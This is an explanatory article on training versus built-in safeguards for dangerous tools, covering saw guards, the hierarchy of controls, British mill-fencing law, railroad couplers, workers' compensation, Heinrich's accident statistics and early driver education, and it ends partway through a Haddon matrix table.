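# Operator Training and Built-in Safeguards, from Factory Machines to AI

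## Training, warnings and engineered safeguards

People try to prevent injuries from dangerous tools by training or warning users and by building safeguards into the tools. Operator training, usually called user education for consumer products, teaches users how to avoid harm. A warning, such as a label or a page in a manual, identifies a hazard but relies on the user to act on it. An engineered safeguard is a part or feature of the tool that prevents an injury or makes it less severe, such as a cover over a blade or an airbag in a car. Most dangerous tools come with some of each. For about two centuries, makers, employers, users and governments have argued over which to rely on most, who is responsible for preventing harm, and what the benefits and drawbacks of each approach are. Since the early 2020s the argument has extended to AI systems, whose developers can teach people to use them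 carefully or build limits into them.

### The hierarchy of controls on a circular saw

A circular saw cuts with a toothed steel disc that a motor spins at high speed. The user pushes a hand-held saw across the wood, while on a table saw the blade sticks up through a slot in the table and the user pushes the wood past it. The user's hand can touch the blade. The cut can also close up and pinch the blade, causing kickback, in which the blade throws the wood or the saw back at the user.

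Safety engineers rank the possible remedies in a list called the hierarchy of controls. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) publishes a widely used version, *Hierarchy of Controls*, with five levels, from generally most to least effective: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment.

Elimination means removing the need to make the cut, for instance by designing a frame around the board lengths the mill sells. Substitution means using a less dangerous tool, such as a handsaw for a few short cuts. A handsaw can still cut a finger, but it has no motor to drive it through the bone.

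Engineering controls keep the same saw and the same cut but put something between the blade and the hand. On a hand-held circular saw, a fixed guard covers the upper half of the blade and a moving guard covers the lower half. *Portable Power Driven Circular Hand Saws*, a rule from the California Department of Industrial Relations, requires the lower guard to open as the saw feeds into the wood and return by itself afterwards. The US industry standard of the 1970s allowed 0.3 seconds for the return, according to *Power Saws* (Pezoldt and Persensky, 1975), a survey of saw makers that the National Bureau of Standards carried out for the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator of household goods. A riving knife, a thin plate just behind the blade, makes kickback less likely by holding the cut open. Washington State also requires a constant-pressure switch, which cuts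 the power when the user lets go (*Make sure portable circular saws are safe to use*, Washington Administrative Code). Interlocks, which stop a machine from running unless a safe condition is met, are engineering controls too. For example, an interlock can prevent a band saw from starting with its blade cover open.

Administrative controls, such as training, written procedures, warning labels and limits on who may use the saw, change how people work. Protective equipment comes last. Safety glasses stop flying chips and ear defenders reduce noise, but such equipment does little to protect against the main hazard, which is the blade cutting a finger.

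*Saw Safety* (Current, Main and Main, 2020) applies this scheme to a floor-mounted table saw, rating each hazard by the severity and probability of harm. For an ordinary cut with no precautions, it rates a serious injury as likely and the risk as high. With the guard, push sticks and standard procedures, the probability drops to remote and the risk to low. Without the guard but with the other precautions, the probability is "unlikely" and the risk medium. These ratings are expert judgments, not based on injury counts. Severity stays at "serious" in all three cases because a guard makes contact with the blade less likely but doesn't make the resulting injury less severe. To reduce severity, a device has to act when contact has begun or is about to, as table saws with active injury mitigation (AIM) do by stopping or retracting the blade within milliseconds.

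In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), William Haddon, a physician and then president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, sorted safety measures by whether they apply before, during or after the event that causes an injury. He applied the scheme to an industrial machine. Shields on moving parts and more careful workers belong before the event. An automatic shutoff for a worker already caught in the machine belongs during it, and an emergency release and medical care come after. Training can appear at any stage, since workers can also learn how to respond once injured.

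### Why training ranks low

Training has to work on every user at every moment. Even if training gets a carpenter to pay proper attention to 999 of every 1,000 cuts, a carpenter who makes 10,000 cuts a year will still make ten without it. A guard covers the blade during those lapses, though it doesn't prevent them.

Even experienced operators can fail to apply what they know. *Employee's fingers amputated by portable circular saw*, an accident summary from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace rules, describes a 1989 case involving an experienced operator. The power cord jammed between the blade and the guard and stopped the saw. The operator turned the saw upside down, steadied it with one hand and pulled at the cord with the other, overlooking the on/off switch. Further training probably would not have taught this operator anything new.

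Haddon drew the general rule from public health, where he wrote that agencies had consistently done better with measures that do not need "the continued, active cooperation of the public". Polio vaccination works without any further care from the child, whereas closing swimming pools to keep children away from the virus would have to work again every summer. The National Academies' *Prevention of Injury*, a chapter of the 1985 report *Injury in America*, compares three ways to prevent household poisonings. Makers can put less than a toxic dose in each container, which requires no effort from parents. Childproof caps have greatly reduced fatal poisonings, but people sometimes leave them off. Telling parents to lock the cabinet after every use is the least effective. The more effort a measure takes, and the more often it must be repeated, the fewer people keep it up. The people at highest risk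 also tend to be the hardest to persuade. For example, teenagers wear seat belts less than adults do, whether or not the law requires it.

These reasons make the ranking plausible but don't prove it. In *What is a safety 'control'?*, a systematic review of the safety literature, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2026) trace one of the earliest formal versions to a 1955 National Safety Council manual, whose three steps were to eliminate the hazard, guard it at its source, and give the operator protective equipment. Later bodies added levels and did not always agree on them. Some American standards, for example, put warnings on a separate level above administrative controls. Raheemy and colleagues cite a study in which Ralph Barnett reviewed 66 publications, found 21 versions of the hierarchy, and concluded that such rankings rest on consensus and speculation. The order is therefore a sensible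 default, but only injury data can show whether a particular guard prevents more injuries than a particular training course.

### Automatic and user-dependent safeguards

Engineered safeguards can be automatic, working without any action or decision by the user, or user-dependent, working only if the user fits them, wears them or leaves them in place. Haddon introduced this distinction in the early 1960s, calling automatic safeguards "passive" and user-dependent ones "active". Many engineers use the same words differently. They call a barrier passive if it works without having to switch on, like a wall, and active if it has to switch on, like an automatic shutdown system. An airbag is therefore passive in Haddon's sense and active in theirs, which is a good reason to avoid both words.

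The fixed upper guard on a hand-held saw works automatically, but the guard on a table saw usually depends on the user. Current and colleagues explain that suppliers ship most saws with the guard detached, to save space and prevent damage, so the buyer has to mount it. Makers also have to leave the guard removable, because some cuts, such as a groove that does not go all the way through the board, cannot be made with it on. Someone then has to put it back each time. Current and colleagues count closing or replacing a guard as an administrative control, because it depends on trusting the operator to do it. On that view, a removable guard belongs partly to the engineering level and partly to the training level.

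Many safeguards still depend partly on the user, and the important difference between them is how much they require and how often. The lower guard of a hand-held saw returns by itself, but a user can wedge it open. Traffic lights at a crossing require pedestrians only to obey them. *Environmental measures to improve pedestrian safety in low- and middle-income countries*, a review of road-safety studies, found that the lights' effect varied with how far road users complied.

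An automatic safeguard can also fail, so someone always has to maintain it. In the accident investigations that Pezoldt and Persensky summarized, guard malfunctions accounted for slightly more than a fifth of injuries with hand-held circular saws, about the same share as kickback. Those cases were not a representative sample, and the files did not record what had gone wrong with the guards.

### Bypassing and risk compensation

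Bypassing a safeguard means removing, disabling or working around it. One maker told Pezoldt and Persensky that the riving knife had been removed from about 90 percent of the saws returned for factory service, even though most of the surveyed engineers agreed that the device would reduce kickback. Saws that need repair may have had rougher use than most, so the figure may not be typical of all saws.

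Users often have reasons for working without a saw guard. In the 15 Ohio workplaces that Current and colleagues visited, sawyers complained that guards hid the line of the cut, that sawdust clouded the plastic, and that a badly aligned guard could snag the board and cause a kickback. A cabinetmaker with more than 25 years in the trade never used one. These workers already knew about the blade, and the researchers concluded that another warning label would not help. They also cite a CPSC survey of injuries on saws whose guards someone had removed, in which the reason was "operational convenience" in 75 percent of the cases. Only five of the 75 saws in Ohio had problems that needed correcting, although the team visited only workplaces where the employer had agreed.

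The person who bypasses a safeguard is not always the person who gets hurt. OSHA's *Employee's leg cut by circular hand saw* describes a 1988 accident at a truss factory, where a foreman handed a worker a saw with its guard wedged back. The worker assumed the foreman wanted the job done that way. The blade bound, and the saw kicked back and cut the worker's thigh to the bone.

Another concern is risk compensation, in which people may take less care because a safeguard makes them feel protected. One company in the Ohio study bought table saws that detect flesh and stop the blade, then left the blade guards off against the maker's advice. That looks like risk compensation, but it is only one firm, and sawyers elsewhere left guards off saws without this feature. Compensation also has to be large to cancel a safeguard's benefit. If a device halves the chance of injury on each risky cut, users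 would have to make twice as many risky cuts to be injured as often as before. The National Academies, looking mainly at car safety rules, reported in 1985 that careful studies of actual behavior had found no increase in risk-taking. Risk compensation needs checking for each device, but the possibility of it is a poor reason to reject a device in advance.

### How to tell whether a measure works

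Raw injury counts are easy to misread. Pezoldt and Persensky started from 1,483 power-saw injuries that a sample of hospital emergency rooms reported in one year, and found that three quarters of the records did not specify the type of saw. In a separate set of investigated accidents, 24 percent of the injuries happened during cuts along the grain. Nobody had counted how often people made each kind of cut, so cutting along the grain might be especially dangerous or might just be what people mostly do with saws.

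An injury rate accounts for differences in exposure by dividing the number of injuries by a measure such as hours worked or machines in use. The National Academies note that US road deaths per mile fell under the federal safety standards, while the total stayed high because there were more vehicles. To compare two groups, researchers divide one rate by the other to get a rate ratio. If one group has six injuries in 100,000 hours of work and another has three in the same number of hours, the rate ratio is 2, meaning the first group's rate is twice the second's.

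If one group has six injuries and another has three, the ratio of 2 could easily be due to luck. For counts *a* and *b*, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). For six and three, this gives a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data) of about 0.5 to 8, so the first group might even be the safer one. Sixty injuries against thirty gives the same ratio with an interval of about 1.3 to 3.1, which is fairly good evidence of a difference.

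A ratio also has to come from groups that were alike beforehand. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the training or safeguard at random, so other differences tend to even out. Trials are rare for severe injuries such as amputations, because they need a great many users to record enough cases. Researchers more often observe groups that already differ in their tools or training, then adjust for factors such as age and experience. In a case-control study, they start with injured people and compare them with similar people who were not injured. The cheapest design compares injuries before and after a change, but it is also the easiest to misread. Boating deaths per 1,000 boats fell after new standards for flotation and life jackets took effect, but the National Academies would not attribute the drop to the standards because nobody could tell what else had changed.

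Another weakness of many training studies is that they measure only what people know or do afterwards, not whether injuries fall. People may not act on what they learn. The National Academies describe intensive efforts at a well-baby clinic that did not stop mothers from leaving knives and matches within reach of small children. Even when behavior changes, injuries can fall less than expected if the people at highest risk don't change. Suppose seat belts halve the risk of death and 80 percent of drivers wear them. Deaths should fall by 40 percent if all drivers are equally at risk, but by only 30 percent if the other 20 percent are reckless drivers who would have accounted for 40 percent of the deaths.

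Studies that counted injuries found mostly discouraging results for safety education. The pedestrian review reports that earlier reviews of randomized trials found no evidence that road-safety education reduces injuries, although the National Academies cite a school program that reduced them among child pedestrians. For workplaces, the systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found that engineering measures were particularly effective when they did not depend on human action.

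### Who bears the duty

Most saw makers in the 1975 survey thought their products were already reasonably safe, and their engineers generally felt that better user skills and habits would do more good than more hardware. They argued that each added safety feature could itself fail, possibly creating a new hazard. Pezoldt and Persensky pointed out that the respondents' jobs depended on the saws then on sale. They also asked how anyone could ensure proper use when manuals and safety instructions had plainly failed to do so.

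Haddon objected to the emphasis on users because it blames injuries on the victims' carelessness and excuses the few executives who could change the product. He did not rule out measures aimed at individuals, but he wanted them judged like any other measure, by how much injury they prevent.

Training can be worth its cost to an employer even if it prevents no injuries, because it can help the employer defend against an OSHA citation. An Ohio workers' compensation consultant advised the employers in Current and colleagues' study to document their guard rules and the discipline for breaking them, because the record would help them show employee misconduct if OSHA cited them.

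Training and safeguards also place burdens on different people at different times. Training has to start again with each new worker. A safeguard costs money at purchase and may reduce the user's visibility or speed on every cut afterwards. According to NIOSH's 2016 version of *Hierarchy of Controls*, eliminating or substituting a hazard can be inexpensive while a process is being designed and difficult once it is running. This is an argument for placing much of the duty on whoever designs the tool, but not all of it, because some cuts still have to be made without the standard guard. The National Academies accept that persuasion may be the only strategy left where nobody has developed automatic protection and the law cannot reach the behavior. A saw guard acts on a moving blade, whereas controls on AI act on information, decisions and workflows, as Raheemy and colleagues note.

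## Factory machines and railways, 1830s to 1930s

### The duty to fence mill machinery

In 1844 Parliament ordered British factory owners to fence off dangerous machinery and made it a crime not to. The UK Parliament's *Later factory legislation* describes the law as in effect Britain's first health and safety act. Owners fought hardest over the duty to fence "mill-gearing". A mill's steam engine turned long iron shafts, many of which ran along the workroom ceilings, and leather straps carried the motion from drums on the shafts to the machines. A loose strap could wrap around a turning shaft and haul up anyone holding it. The shaft could also catch a sleeve or a neckerchief.

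A royal commission had argued for such a duty in 1833, in passages an MP later read out in the debate recorded in Hansard's *Factories Bill*. The commissioners found that the more careful mills had prevented accidents that continued elsewhere. Owners who refused to pay toward an injured worker's treatment usually blamed the worker's heedlessness. The commissioners rejected that excuse for children, whose indiscretion an owner should have "presumed, and guarded against". For adults, they argued that an accident was itself evidence that the victim had been as careful as he could, since people rarely risk a limb on purpose. That doesn't follow, because people who want to keep their limbs can still have careless moments. But fences are meant to protect people in those moments, so the flaw does little to weaken the case for fencing. Some manufacturers suggested that inspectors should tell them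 what to fence, and that an owner who complied should bear no further responsibility. The commissioners agreed to the role for inspectors but refused to release owners from responsibility.

The 1844 Act required owners to fence all mill-gearing, whatever its height, but the inspectors let them leave shafts unfenced if they ran more than seven feet above the floor. In January 1854 the inspectors announced that they would enforce the full duty. A deputation of mill owners persuaded the Home Secretary, Lord Palmerston, to suspend the order and suggest milder precautions, which few owners adopted. A year later the government withdrew the concession, and Palmerston explained that the object of the law was "to prevent accidents, not to punish for them". Henry Morley told this story in *Fencing with Humanity* (1855), published in *Household Words*, the weekly magazine that Charles Dickens edited.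 Some owners blamed workers for disobeying orders. Morley replied that every mill had to display a notice of the fencing duty, so owners who left shafts unfenced were themselves disobeying a posted order.

In the spring of 1855, mill owners formed the National Association of Factory Occupiers to resist having to case their shafting. According to *Our Wicked Mis-statements* (Morley and Dickens, 1856), the founders first announced that the association would pay members' fines, then disowned the plan when they saw the legal danger. The owners argued that casing miles of shafting would ruin them, and that cotton dust would collect inside the wooden casing and set the mills on fire. They also thought overhead shafts posed little danger to "prudent persons".

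Inspectors had evidence on the first two points. At a factory in Hyde, near Manchester, one of them asked the manager to take down a length of casing that had been up for more than six months, and Morley reported that it had no dust inside. Morley and Dickens gave prices from three Scottish factories, which work out at between fourpence and a shilling a foot. The Earl of Derby told the House of Lords that the biggest mills had eight or nine miles of shafting. At those prices, casing all of it would have cost each mill roughly £700 to £2,400, a real expense but unlikely to ruin the cotton trade. A cheaper device, the strap-hook, kept a loose strap from wrapping around the shaft. The inspector for Yorkshire had strap-hooks in about 1,500 of his 2,000 factories and had heard of no accident from a wrapped strap in six months.

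The fines gave owners little reason to spend even this much. Derby explained in the debate recorded in Hansard that the penalty for unfenced gearing was £2 to £5. In *Ground in the Mill* (1854), Morley complained that a large firm had paid £10 after a woman's death, when negligently killing a neighbor's horse would have cost it £40 or more.

Harriet Martineau, a well-known writer on political economy, took the owners' side in a pamphlet that the association published. According to Fielding and Smith (1970), in *Hard Times and the Factory Controversy*, Martineau held that casing machinery to a height of seven feet was enough, and that anyone who went higher, even in the course of work, was responsible for their own safety. Morley and Dickens replied that workers went up there because the job required it. Putting a strap back on a moving pulley was a common cause of death, and Martineau's own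 pamphlet quoted an engineer who wanted a ready way to do it with the mill running. Another man was only packing yarn when the wind blew a cart cover against a shaft and he was dragged in. Morley and Dickens judged from the inquest reports they received that at least half of the dead deserved no blame, though they gave no systematic count.

The two sides also disagreed about the number of casualties. Martineau counted twelve deaths a year, while Morley had written that the shafts killed or mangled two thousand people a year. Martineau's figure covered only deaths from direct contact with a shaft, and it matches the inspectors' count of six in half a year. Morley's figure included injuries from every kind of factory machine, and he and Dickens admitted to using "unfenced shafts" as shorthand for the whole dispute. They cited 39 deaths from all factory machinery in the latest year. None of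 these figures shows how many people the shafts above seven feet had hurt, which was the point on which the owners and the inspectors disagreed. Fielding and Smith compared the texts and sided with Dickens. They are probably right about the cost of compliance and the workers' reasons for climbing, but Martineau was more careful than Morley in counting shaft deaths.

The courts made a compromise harder. One judge ruled that a shaft high enough to be out of reach was already "securely fenced", but the Court of Queen's Bench overruled him because the 1844 Act covered all gearing. Lord Campbell, who had given that decision, then supported changing the law, telling the Lords that he doubted its framers had meant what they wrote. The Act of 1856 freed owners from fencing gearing that young people were unlikely to approach, unless an inspector had declared it dangerous, so somebody usually had to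 notice the danger before an owner had to fence a high shaft. It also let owners take disputes to arbitration and raised the fine for dangerous gearing to the £5 to £20 that already applied to other machinery. According to Hansard, one MP objected during the debates that the draft named only children and young persons, saying that women's clothes were the most likely to catch.

### Who paid for an accident

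American states gave their early factory and railroad commissions little power, so an injured worker's main remedy was to sue. The common law, which judges had built up case by case, required the worker to prove that the employer had been negligent. Even then the employer had three defenses. Assumption of risk barred the claim if the worker had known of the danger and stayed in the job. Contributory negligence barred it if the worker's own carelessness had helped cause the injury. The fellow-servant rule barred it if the careless person was another employee. Suppose a brakeman lost a hand between two railroad cars because the engineer backed up too fast. The claim could fail because the brakeman knew the work was dangerous, because he might have pulled his hand away sooner, or because he and the engineer worked for the same company.

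According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, surveys from around 1900 found that only about half of the families of workers killed on the job recovered anything, and that the average payment was about half a year's wages. Employers defended the liability rules because they saw no reason to pay for accidents they had not caused. In principle, wages could also make up for the danger if workers refused risky jobs that didn't pay extra, and Aldrich thinks some employers may have had to offer more. But workers can only bargain over risks they understand, and an employer who adds a guard saves on that extra pay only if workers notice that the job has become safer. Aldrich argues that because lawsuits cost employers so little, American firms developed productive and very dangerous methods.

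### The railroad coupler

Coupling railroad cars was among the worst of these jobs. In the old American system, an iron link joined the cars, with a pin through each end. Railroad workers called the device the "man killer". *Automatic Couplings and the Safety of Railway Workers*, an International Labour Office study from about 1924, describes how a worker stood between the cars as they came together, guided the link into its socket with one hand and snatched the hand away before the buffers met. He dropped in the pin with his other hand.

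*The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) describes how railroads generally trained new workers by having them watch a task, do it, and then teach it to someone else. The work remained dangerous even for experienced workers, and people judged a brakeman's experience by how many fingers he had lost.

The automatic coupler changed the task so that nobody had to hold anything between the cars, however tired or badly trained the crew. In Ely Janney's design, each car has a hinged iron knuckle, and the two knuckles lock together when the cars meet. A lever at the side of the car releases them. The coupler removed the deadliest reason for stepping between cars, but workers still had to do so to connect brake hoses.

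The new coupler also saved the railroads labor, which helps explain why they began installing it after 1888, before any federal law required it. Crews had no reason to bypass it, because it was quicker than the old one. Workers did have reasons to bypass some other railroad safeguards. McDonald recounts that the first American railroad worker to die in service, in 1831, was a fireman who had reportedly held down the boiler's safety valve because its noise annoyed him.

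Couplers had a further problem that saw guards do not have, which is that they work only in matching pairs. A railroad that fitted automatic couplers still received other companies' cars, and state laws on equipment conflicted. In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act for railroads that crossed state lines. U.S. Congress' *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* required:

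- from July 1895, handholds on the ends and sides of cars;
- from January 1898, couplers that joined "automatically by impact" and that workers could release without going between the cars;
- from the same date, enough power brakes on each train for the engineer to control its speed without brakemen on the roofs.

The coupler clause was close to a performance standard, a rule that sets the result a product must achieve and leaves the design to the maker. Each violation carried a $100 penalty. The law let the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, extend the deadlines, and the commission postponed full compliance until 1900.

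Section 8 of the Act stopped railroads from arguing in court that a worker injured by an illegal car had assumed the risk by staying in the job after learning of the defect. The section didn't mention contributory negligence, and railroads went on using that defense. In the Arrighi case (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, 1904), the railroad had asked the trial judge for a verdict on the ground that the worker's own negligence contributed to the injury, and the judge refused. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could not excuse defective safety equipment by showing that it had taken reasonable care of it. That year Congress barred the assumption-of-risk defense wherever a railroad's breach of any safety statute had contributed to an injury, a rule now in the U.S. Code (1958). The assumption-of-risk argument returned a century later in the dispute over table saws.

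McDonald reprints yearly counts of trainmen killed or injured while coupling and uncoupling cars. The rates below are those counts divided by the number of trainmen employed.

| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 141 | 2,457 | 0.63 | 10.9 |
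| 1907 | 317,808 | 272 | 4,062 | 0.86 | 12.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

From 1893 to 1908 the death rate fell by 59 percent and the injury rate by 77 percent. These declines are too large to be due to chance. The ratio of the 1908 death rate to the 1893 rate is 0.41 (95 percent confidence interval about 0.34 to 0.49).

Other things also changed in those years. Deaths fell from 310 to 181 between 1893 and 1894 alone, far too quickly for new couplers to account for all of the drop. A depression had begun, and the railroads employed 11 percent fewer trainmen. Slumps tend to make work safer because there is less of it and fewer workers are new. Air brakes and handholds were also spreading. Better accident reporting, however, would have made the later years look worse than they were.

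The slump cannot explain the whole decline, because the coupling death rate in 1907, a year of very heavy traffic, was half that of 1893. Comparing coupling injuries with other railroad injuries gives even stronger evidence. According to the International Labour Office's figures, nonfatal coupling injuries fell from 12.9 per thousand railroad employees in 1893 to 2.4 in 1907, while all other nonfatal injuries rose from about 23 to 50 per thousand. Fuller reporting must explain some of that rise, but it should have raised the coupling figures too. Coupling itself had become much safer, and the new coupler is by far the most likely cause. It is harder to say how much the law contributed, because the railroads had already started adopting the coupler.

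Britain kept its hand-operated couplings. Aldrich gives a coupling death rate for British trainmen of 0.94 per thousand in 1889 and 0.74 in 1901, when the American rate was 0.78. The automatic coupler had brought the American rate from about twice the British rate to roughly the same level. A British official credited better lighting, discipline and above all the shunting pole, which let workers couple freight cars without stepping between them. The pole was a cheap safeguard that depended on its user, and it seems to have worked well. British inspectors also thought the companies' safety rules made automatic couplers unnecessary. But the International Labour Office thought railroad workers must be breaking rules of this kind every day, because "a strict observance of them would practically amount to sabotage".

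### Pittsburgh and workers' compensation

In 1910 the lawyer Crystal Eastman published *Work-Accidents and the Law*, the most influential American study of who was to blame for deaths at work. Eastman had investigated a year of fatal accidents in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. In a speech reprinted by Speaking While Female, an archive of women's speeches, Eastman counted 526 dead, including 195 steelworkers, 125 railroad workers and 71 miners. The book groups the cases by industry and type of work to show how the accidents happened. It then uses evidence largely from the inquests to group them by who was responsible, to show why they happened.

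Eastman found nobody responsible in about 30 percent of the cases. Lawsuits that paid only when the employer was at fault could not help those families, even if the courts decided every case correctly. Seventy percent of the dead were skilled or trained men, so ignorance probably doesn't explain most of the deaths. Skilled men may also have had the more dangerous jobs, so the figure doesn't show that skill was useless. Inquests were also a limited source because the victim was not there to give his side. Eastman did not claim to have settled what proportion of accidents was preventable.

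Workers' compensation removed the question of fault from most claims, because the employer paid a fixed amount for every injury at work. New York passed the first state law in 1910, and 44 states passed laws between 1911 and 1921. Businesses liked the predictable costs, and unions liked the more certain benefits. On the railroads, Congress kept lawsuits but weakened the employers' defenses. According to Aldrich, a death that had once cost a railroad company perhaps $200 now cost about $2,000.

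Suppose a guard would prevent one death every 20 years. If a death costs the company $200, the guard is worth up to $10 a year to the company. If that cost rises to $2,000, the guard is worth up to $100 a year, and many guards that would have cost more than they saved now save the company money.

Aldrich reports that large firms began to guard machines and power sources, while machinery makers developed safer designs. Large firms also hired safety engineers, formed safety committees, and founded the National Safety Council in 1913 to share information. Small firms improved less. Their insurers charged them essentially the same premium whether they had many accidents or few, so installing a guard saved them almost no money. This difference between large and small firms is some of the best evidence that financial incentives influenced safety.

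In the steel industry, deaths fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–1913 to 0.13 in 1937–1939, and injuries fell from 44.1 to 11.7. Guards were only part of the reason. Workers also changed jobs less often, so fewer of them were new. Electric power improved the lighting and made power transmission less dangerous, because machines with their own motors didn't need the overhead shafts whose fencing Martineau and Dickens had argued over.

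### "Safety First" and the careless worker

Companies that bought guards also tried to change how their workers behaved. Under the slogan "Safety First", they put up posters, held meetings and made hard hats and safety glasses compulsory. Injuries fell in many of these firms, but the campaigns came at the same time as guards, safety departments and higher accident costs, so national injury totals can't show how much the campaigns contributed.

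Some researchers noticed that a small share of employees had a large share of the accidents, and concluded that certain people were inherently accident-prone. If so, an employer could prevent most injuries by finding these people and transferring or dismissing them.

Luck alone produces much the same pattern. Suppose 1,000 equally careful workers do identical jobs and have a total of 500 accidents a year, at random. The Poisson formula, which gives the spread of random events, predicts that about 607 of them will have no accident, 303 will have one, and 90 will have two or more. Those 90 are 9 percent of the workforce, and they will have 39 percent of the accidents. The next year, most of the workers with two or more accidents will be different people. Differences between machines add to the effect, because workers who run more dangerous presses will have more accidents. Some people probably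 are more careless than others, but one year's accident records are a poor way to find them. *Occupational Safety and Workmens Compensation*, a chapter in a compendium on workers' compensation, describes as largely discredited the idea that a few such people account for most accidents at work.

The most lasting claim about careless workers came from H. W. Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company, who attributed 88 percent of accidents to unsafe acts in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the figure was based on 75,000 cases, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. Heinrich pictured an accident as a row of falling dominoes. A person's background led to a personal fault, which led to an unsafe act or a physical hazard, then the accident, and finally the injury.

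Heinrich assigned each case to one main cause, either the person's act or the physical conditions. Most accidents need both, as when a worker reaches toward an unguarded blade. Suppose that out of 100 accidents, 28 involve only an unsafe act, 12 involve only a dangerous machine, and 60 involve both. A clerk who records an unsafe act whenever there is one attributes 88 percent of the accidents to unsafe acts, while a clerk who records a dangerous machine whenever there is one attributes 72 percent of the same accidents to machines.

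The two percentages also don't show which remedy would work better. In this example, perfect behavior would have prevented 88 accidents and perfect machines 72, but perfect behavior is unattainable. The count may have been skewed further by the supervisors who completed the original reports. According to Think Insights, a management website, they generally blamed the worker without looking for deeper causes. Plant managers, who supplied most of the cases, also had an obvious interest in blaming workers.

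Heinrich also reportedly changed some of the classifications, though the evidence is thin. TapRooT's *Where Does the Accident Pyramid Come From?* quotes a since-deactivated web page claiming that the records originally attributed 73 percent of cases to unsafe acts, and that Heinrich added another 15 percent that had been classified as unsafe conditions. If this is true, it mainly confirms how much the result depended on the sorting rule.

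Heinrich urged employers to control physical hazards however strongly the statistics pointed to personal faults. One of his ten axioms held that management had the best opportunity to prevent accidents and should take responsibility for doing so. LoMastro, a modern defender of Heinrich interviewed by Safety+Health, argued that an unsafe act need not be deliberate, since the worker may have had poor training or the wrong tools. LoMastro also said that Heinrich's numbers were only a theory and "never meant to be statistical data". The first point is fair, and it moves much of the responsibility back to the employer. The second weakens Heinrich's case, because without the data there is little reason to believe the 88 percent figure.

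The safety engineer Manuele (2011) calls it a myth that unsafe acts are the principal cause of accidents at work. He also rejects a second idea from Heinrich's book, that reducing accidents will reduce severe injuries in proportion. Heinrich had estimated that for every serious injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents with no injury, and many safety managers took this to mean that preventing small mishaps would prevent large ones. But a campaign that halves cut fingers in a mill may not prevent the deaths that a shaft causes every few years. The coupler figures are another reason to doubt the idea, since injuries fell by 77 percent and deaths by only 59 percent, although changes in reporting may explain part of the gap.

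Heinrich's percentage was far more popular than his advice about machines. Some later advocates of behavior-based safety, which tries to prevent accidents by observing and correcting what workers do, raised the share of accidents attributed to unsafe acts to 95 percent. Road safety campaigners, meanwhile, were putting most of the blame on drivers.

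## Cars and drivers, 1940s to 1980s

For the first half of the twentieth century, most people who worked on American road safety blamed crashes on drivers who sped, drank or made mistakes. Their remedy was to teach people to drive well and have the police punish those who didn't. Engineers improved the roads, but few people asked carmakers to change the car. A driver in 1950 usually had no seat belt and sat facing a rigid steering column and a hard metal dashboard.

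### Driver education in schools

High schools did much of the teaching. *Research Agenda for an Improved Novice Driver Education Program* (Smith, 1994), a report to Congress from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), dates the first known course for new drivers to 1916 and the first recorded school class to the early 1930s. In 1949 a national conference recommended at least 30 hours in the classroom and 6 behind the wheel, a formula that many schools still followed in the 1990s. Enrollment in public high schools grew from about 200,000 students in 1947 to 1.3 million in 1967, according to *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum* (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009).

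Many of the early studies supporting these courses simply compared students who had chosen to take driver education with students who had not. Promoters produced studies reporting that the courses cut crashes and deaths by half or more, according to Streetsblog USA's *Does Drivers Ed Really Make Roads Safer* (2025), and most of the 30 studies covered in a 1964 review were favorable. But in 1969 McGuire and Kersh showed that the graduates were more likely to be female, came from richer families and later drove fewer miles, according to *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training* (Farmer and Wells, 2015). Such students would probably have had fewer crashes without any lessons. In another study, the difference in crashes disappeared once the researchers controlled for intelligence and social class.

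Insurers had offered discounts to driver education graduates since 1952. The discounts made sense even if the courses taught nothing useful, as long as teenagers who completed them crashed less often than those who didn't.

### Surviving the crash

Hugh De Haven, who had survived a plane crash as a trainee pilot in the First World War, studied what happens to the body in a crash rather than what causes the crash. In 1942 he published an analysis of people who had survived falls of 50 to 150 feet. Much depended on what they landed on. *Survival following a vertical free fall from 300 feet*, a case report on a rock climber, explains that concrete stops a falling body almost instantly, while a softer surface slows it gradually.

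If air resistance is ignored, the average deceleration in multiples of gravity (*g*) is the height of the fall divided by the stopping distance. Someone who falls 50 feet and stops within 3 inches undergoes an average of about 200 *g*. If the surface gives way by 3 feet, the average is about 17 *g*.

The same arithmetic applies to cars. Hitting a wall at 30 miles per hour is like falling 30 feet. An unbelted driver keeps moving at 30 while the front of the car crumples, then hits the steering column. If the driver's chest stops within 2 inches, the average deceleration is 180 *g*. A belt makes the driver slow down with the car, over perhaps 2 feet and at about 15 *g*. A steering column that collapses under load also increases the stopping distance. De Haven compared protecting people in a crash to packing fragile goods for shipping.

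William Haddon's matrix puts crash prevention and crash survival in the same table. Its rows are the three stages that Haddon also applied to industrial machines: before, during and after the event. Its columns are the person, the vehicle and the surroundings, and some versions, such as the one in *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies*, split the surroundings into physical and social. Suppose that in 1965 a 17-year-old driving home at night takes a wet curve too fast, leaves the road and hits a tree. The matrix for this crash might look like this:

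| | Driver | Car | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Little experience, too much speed | Worn tires, weak brakes | Unlit curve with no warning sign; a law that lets new drivers out alone at night |
| During | No belt on | Rigid steering column, door latch that springs open | Tree beside the road, no guardrail |
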